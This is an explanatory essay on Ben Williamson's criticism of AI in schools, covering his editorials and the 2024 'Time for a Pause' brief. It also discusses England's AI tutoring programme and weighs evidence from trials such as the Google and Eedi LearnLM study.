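Williamson has been an editor of *Learning, Media and Technology* since at least 2020. The peer-reviewed journal covers digital media in education and publishes a good deal of critical edtech research. Its editors choose reviewers, decide which articles to accept and write editorials about what they think the field should study. His fellow editors have included Rebecca Eynon of the University of Oxford, John Potter of University College London, and Felicitas Macgilchrist, who studies educational media in Germany. Eynon also co-wrote the 2022 essay on edtech's investors.

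When schools closed in spring 2020, Williamson, Eynon and Potter wrote the editorial *Pandemic politics, pedagogies and practices*. They wanted researchers to look beyond the rush to teach online and study pupils who lacked a suitable device or connection at home, as well as companies that treated the closures as a business opportunity. They warned that the effects on public education might outlast the emergency. Williamson's University of Edinburgh page also lists his 2021 article *Education technology seizes a pandemic opening*.

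Later in 2020, Williamson and Eynon published *Historical threads, missing links, and future directions in AI in education*. Researchers had worked on AI for teaching for decades before companies began to promote it heavily to schools, and the two editors wanted readers to consider current claims about it in light of that history. *Re-examining AI, automation and datafication in education* followed in January 2023, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, Williamson, Macgilchrist and Potter discussed AI together with automation and datafication, which the journal had covered for years.

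Like most critical edtech researchers, the editors in these editorials largely left the question of whether a technology teaches well to other researchers. Some of those researchers work for the companies that make the products.

### Time for a Pause

In March 2024, Williamson gave governments detailed advice in *Time for a Pause*, a policy brief about American schools published by the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado Boulder. He wrote it with Alex Molnar, a director of the center, and Faith Boninger, who manages its publications. They argued that schools should stop adopting AI until the public had some control over it (Williamson, Molnar and Boninger, 2024).

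Their first premise is that public schools serve democratic life, so the public must be able to direct them openly. But companies keep the workings of many AI systems secret, and nobody can fully explain some of the others, so a parent or an official may be unable to find out why software labelled a pupil "at-risk". They also point to the record of earlier edtech, including a breach at one company, Illuminate, that exposed the data of at least a million pupils.

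They think the evidence that AI improves learning is weak. They say the studies tend to be small, ambiguous and not independent enough, and measure little besides engagement and test scores. Researchers often depend on a company's model, and once the company withdraws it, nobody can repeat the study. Finally, they argue that once AI has become part of a school's everyday systems, the school can remove it only by dismantling those systems.

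Their main example is Khanmigo, an AI tutor that the non-profit Khan Academy launched in March 2023 using OpenAI's GPT-4. Khan Academy charged school districts $60 per pupil a year. It told users to check Khanmigo's answers against textbooks and other trusted sources, and it limited pupils' time with the tutor because long conversations made "poor AI behavior" more likely. The authors ask why anyone would bother with such a product. They also object to its idea of learning, in which pupils give acceptable answers to set tasks and the teacher receives a report on their performance.

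The authors ask school leaders to pause voluntarily, and federal and state governments to prohibit schools from adopting AI applications in the meantime. They set no end date. The pause would end when governments and districts had met several conditions:

- Each state has an independent body that approves the teaching method and programming of every digital product before a school uses it, and reviews both periodically afterwards.
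- State regulators can see how a product works. A school may use an opaque one only after giving them a well-developed case that nothing else would achieve a valid purpose and that it improves on existing practice.
- School districts have strict rules on transparency and accountability, and the public has received "compelling evidence", or a clear explanation, that the product is better than teaching without digital technology.

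A good trial might satisfy the evidence condition. The rule on opaque products is far harder to meet, because even the developers of large language models cannot fully explain how a model arrives at an answer, and teachers always have other ways to teach a topic such as fractions. Taken literally, the rule would turn the pause into a nearly permanent ban on today's AI tutors.

In a keynote in Utrecht on 7 November 2024, which the National Education Policy Center republished, Williamson called AI in education a "public problem", an idea he took from the sociologist Mike Ananny. A public problem, like climate change, affects everyone at least indirectly, so people should debate and manage it together instead of leaving it to private companies. AI could be a public problem in this sense even if it worked very well.

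New York City and Los Angeles both limited generative AI in classrooms in late summer 2026, according to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), while Miami-Dade gave Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students. The restrictions are hard to credit to the 2024 brief, since parents had their own reasons. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* describes a New York mother who joined a campaign for a moratorium after her son told her AI reading assessments were replacing physical books in his class.

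Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies in November that could show whether AI caused a change in education, up from 20 in March. Five of the new studies of tools for pupils took place in American schools, where there had been none, though the reviewers caution against generalizing the findings to all American schools.

One forecast in the brief looks too gloomy so far. The authors thought that false information from AI was unlikely to go away and might get worse as AI-written text spread across the web. In a British trial a year later, human tutors found five factual errors in 3,617 messages from an AI tutor. The software had given the AI tutor the question and an explanation of the pupil's likely mistake, which made errors easier to avoid.

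### England's plan for AI tutors

In August 2026 Williamson published a 17-page article on AI tutors in England, along with a post on Code Acts in Education, the blog he had kept since his Stirling years. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes summarises its argument. Williamson calls the government's method "experimental futuring", extending the term that he and Komljenovic had used for investors. Officials test a possible future on a small scale and expect the tests to lead to a national system. He traces three stages over three years:

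1. **Prototype.** The government has a company build something to show that an idea is feasible. Williamson had described an early case in Utrecht, where he said that the firm Faculty AI had built a marking prototype for the Department for Education. The firm then won a £3 million contract for a "content store" of official teaching materials that companies could use to develop AI.
2. **Pilot.** Schools try out the products and become what Williamson calls "living laboratories". The department launched a programme of edtech "testbeds" in May 2025, according to the UK government's *AI in education*. In January 2026 the Department for Education (2026) announced £23 million to expand it to more than 1,000 schools and colleges.
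3. **National standard.** The government scales up a standardised model of AI tutoring and expects it to have an impact on schools nationwide.

The government offered each successful bidder £300,000 to develop and test an AI tutor under teachers' supervision. The tutors would cover English, maths, science and modern languages for pupils in Years 9 and 10, aged 13 to 15, according to MadeForMums' *Government invites tech firms to build safe AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils*. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reported the choice of companies in June. The six include Pearson with Anthropic, and Google with the British maths platform Eedi, according to a Dawson College website's summary of Williamson's post. The UK government gives the number as eight on its programme page, which would match if officials counted both partners in each of those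 pairs.

The national standard is the least advanced part. In July 2026 the government's benchmark for AI tutors was still in "discovery", the stage before anyone builds anything. Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026) reports that in August the government hired a consultancy for £300,000 to write standards for how teachers should use AI. The Independent's *Schools in Britain set for major change* reports that the government nevertheless wants AI tutors available across the country by the end of 2027.

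Williamson objects that moving from prototype to pilot to standard leaves no room to ask whether schools should have AI tutors at all. Building a prototype and piloting it can show that a company can make one and how teachers get on with it. By the time officials write a standard, they treat the main decision as made, although AI may be a "social and public problem deserving of wider democratic deliberation". He also doubts that AI will develop predictably enough for such a fixed sequence.

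There has been some public discussion. Elected ministers announced the plan, and the House of Commons Education Committee heard about schools' difficulties with AI in September 2026 (Tes, *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance*, 2026). But Kenney (2026), in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, reported that human tutors were still asking the government to consult them in June, the month it chose the companies. They worried that the tools would lack human oversight.

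Schools in England also choose their own edtech, as the Department for Education acknowledges in its plans for the testbeds, so a national standard would not by itself require any school to use an AI tutor. A head teacher with no money for human tutors may still feel they have little choice.

This criticism is in some tension with the 2024 brief, in which Williamson and his co-authors wanted a public body to vet every digital product. England could use such a body. A government-funded pilot found that many edtech companies make claims about their products, most of them "impossible to substantiate", according to *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026). A national benchmark might help schools recognise such claims. However, the body proposed in the brief would be independent, and schools would wait for its approval. In England, the department developing the benchmark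 also promotes AI tutors and pays companies to build them.

### The case for AI tutors

Ministers justify AI tutoring by pointing out that wealthier children are far more likely to have a private tutor. They say AI could give one-to-one help to up to 450,000 children a year who receive free school meals, Whittaker reports in *Ministers to trial AI tutoring in England’s schools*. That is the number of pupils who might get access, and it doesn't measure how much they would learn. Soon after the announcement, experts told Chantler-Hicks that the evidence was "in its infancy" (*DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompts calls for more research*).

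The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, made a broader case the same month in *Generation Ready*. Crowley-Carbery and West (2026) argue that governments have got most of what they can out of the usual education policies, yet the attainment gap remains wide and teachers keep leaving. They conclude that England should scale up safe, high-quality AI in its schools. If they are right about the usual policies, a pause would also do harm, mostly to the pupils whom schools already serve badly.

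Much then depends on whether AI tutors work. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a seven-week trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. Pupils answered multiple-choice maths questions on Eedi, and a wrong first answer in a unit triggered help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive written hints and 74 to have tutoring by text chat. Each chat went at random to either a human tutor or LearnLM, a version of Gemini trained for teaching. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could rewrite it before the pupil saw it.

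| Pupils who, after help, … | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| corrected the original mistake at once | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| got at least one question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring clearly beat hints at getting pupils to correct a mistake. On the next topic, pupils tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those tutored by humans, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The team estimates a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. That is encouraging but far from settled, and one question on the next topic is a modest test of lasting learning.

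The human supervisors matter more than the headline result suggests. All 17 were experienced, qualified teachers, and they approved 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts with at most two characters changed. They most often stepped in to change the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to move on. A class teacher with 30 pupils could not check every message, so the trial is poor evidence for an AI tutor that works without close supervision.

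In a blog post from mid-2026, summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *The problem with evidence production on AI in education* (2026), Williamson complained that many studies of AI in education use control groups that are not comparable, and that reviewers then combine them into inflated claims. The Google and Eedi trial holds up well against that complaint because it used random assignment and a demanding comparison with human tutors. It is weaker on independence, because the two companies tested their own product and are now one of the pairs that the government is paying to develop a tutor.

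A second trial should provide more evidence about lasting effects. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) describes a trial in which about 1,200 pupils in ten schools would each get one kind of help from April to June 2026 and then take a standardised maths test. One group would get written material, another would get human tutors, and the two largest would get a supervised AI tutor, either with or without information about the pupil's past work. Eedi designed the trial mainly to compare the two AI versions, so the trial may not detect a small difference between AI and human tutors. Eedi has not yet published results.

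Other research is less favourable or still to come. *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths*, published by Tes on 1 December 2026, reported a study in which one AI tool struggled to give pupils good feedback. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces randomised trials of how AI affects learning in English secondary schools, planned for spring and summer 2027. The government wants its AI tutors ready by the end of 2027, leaving little time to change course if the results are bad.

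Some critics reject the comparison with private tuition. Tollon and Wieczorek told Parliament in *Written evidence by Dr. Fabio Tollon and Dr. Michał Wieczorek (AIE0099)* that children also need to learn alongside one another, and that affluent families who pay for a tutor are buying more than personalised instruction. In Schools Week's *AI tutors won’t fix inequality in education but AI just might*, a writer who supports the decision to explore AI tutors still thinks that presenting them as the answer for poorer pupils "risks clouding the issue".

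If Eedi's larger trial showed that an AI tutor raises maths scores as much as a human tutor does, ministers would have a much better reason to expect disadvantaged pupils to benefit, at least in maths and with supervision. The result might also provide the compelling evidence that *Time for a Pause* calls for. It would not settle who may keep a record of each child's mistakes, whether a school should spend its money on a subscription that becomes an asset for the company, or whether parents and teachers get a say before their school signs up.

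A lack of public debate does not show that AI tutors teach badly, either, and a public that debated them might well choose to have them. In 2024 Williamson and his co-authors relied on both the weak evidence for AI tutors and the lack of democratic debate. Every good trial weakens the argument from evidence but not the democratic argument. However, the democratic argument offers nothing to a pupil who needs help with maths this year and whose parents cannot pay for a tutor.
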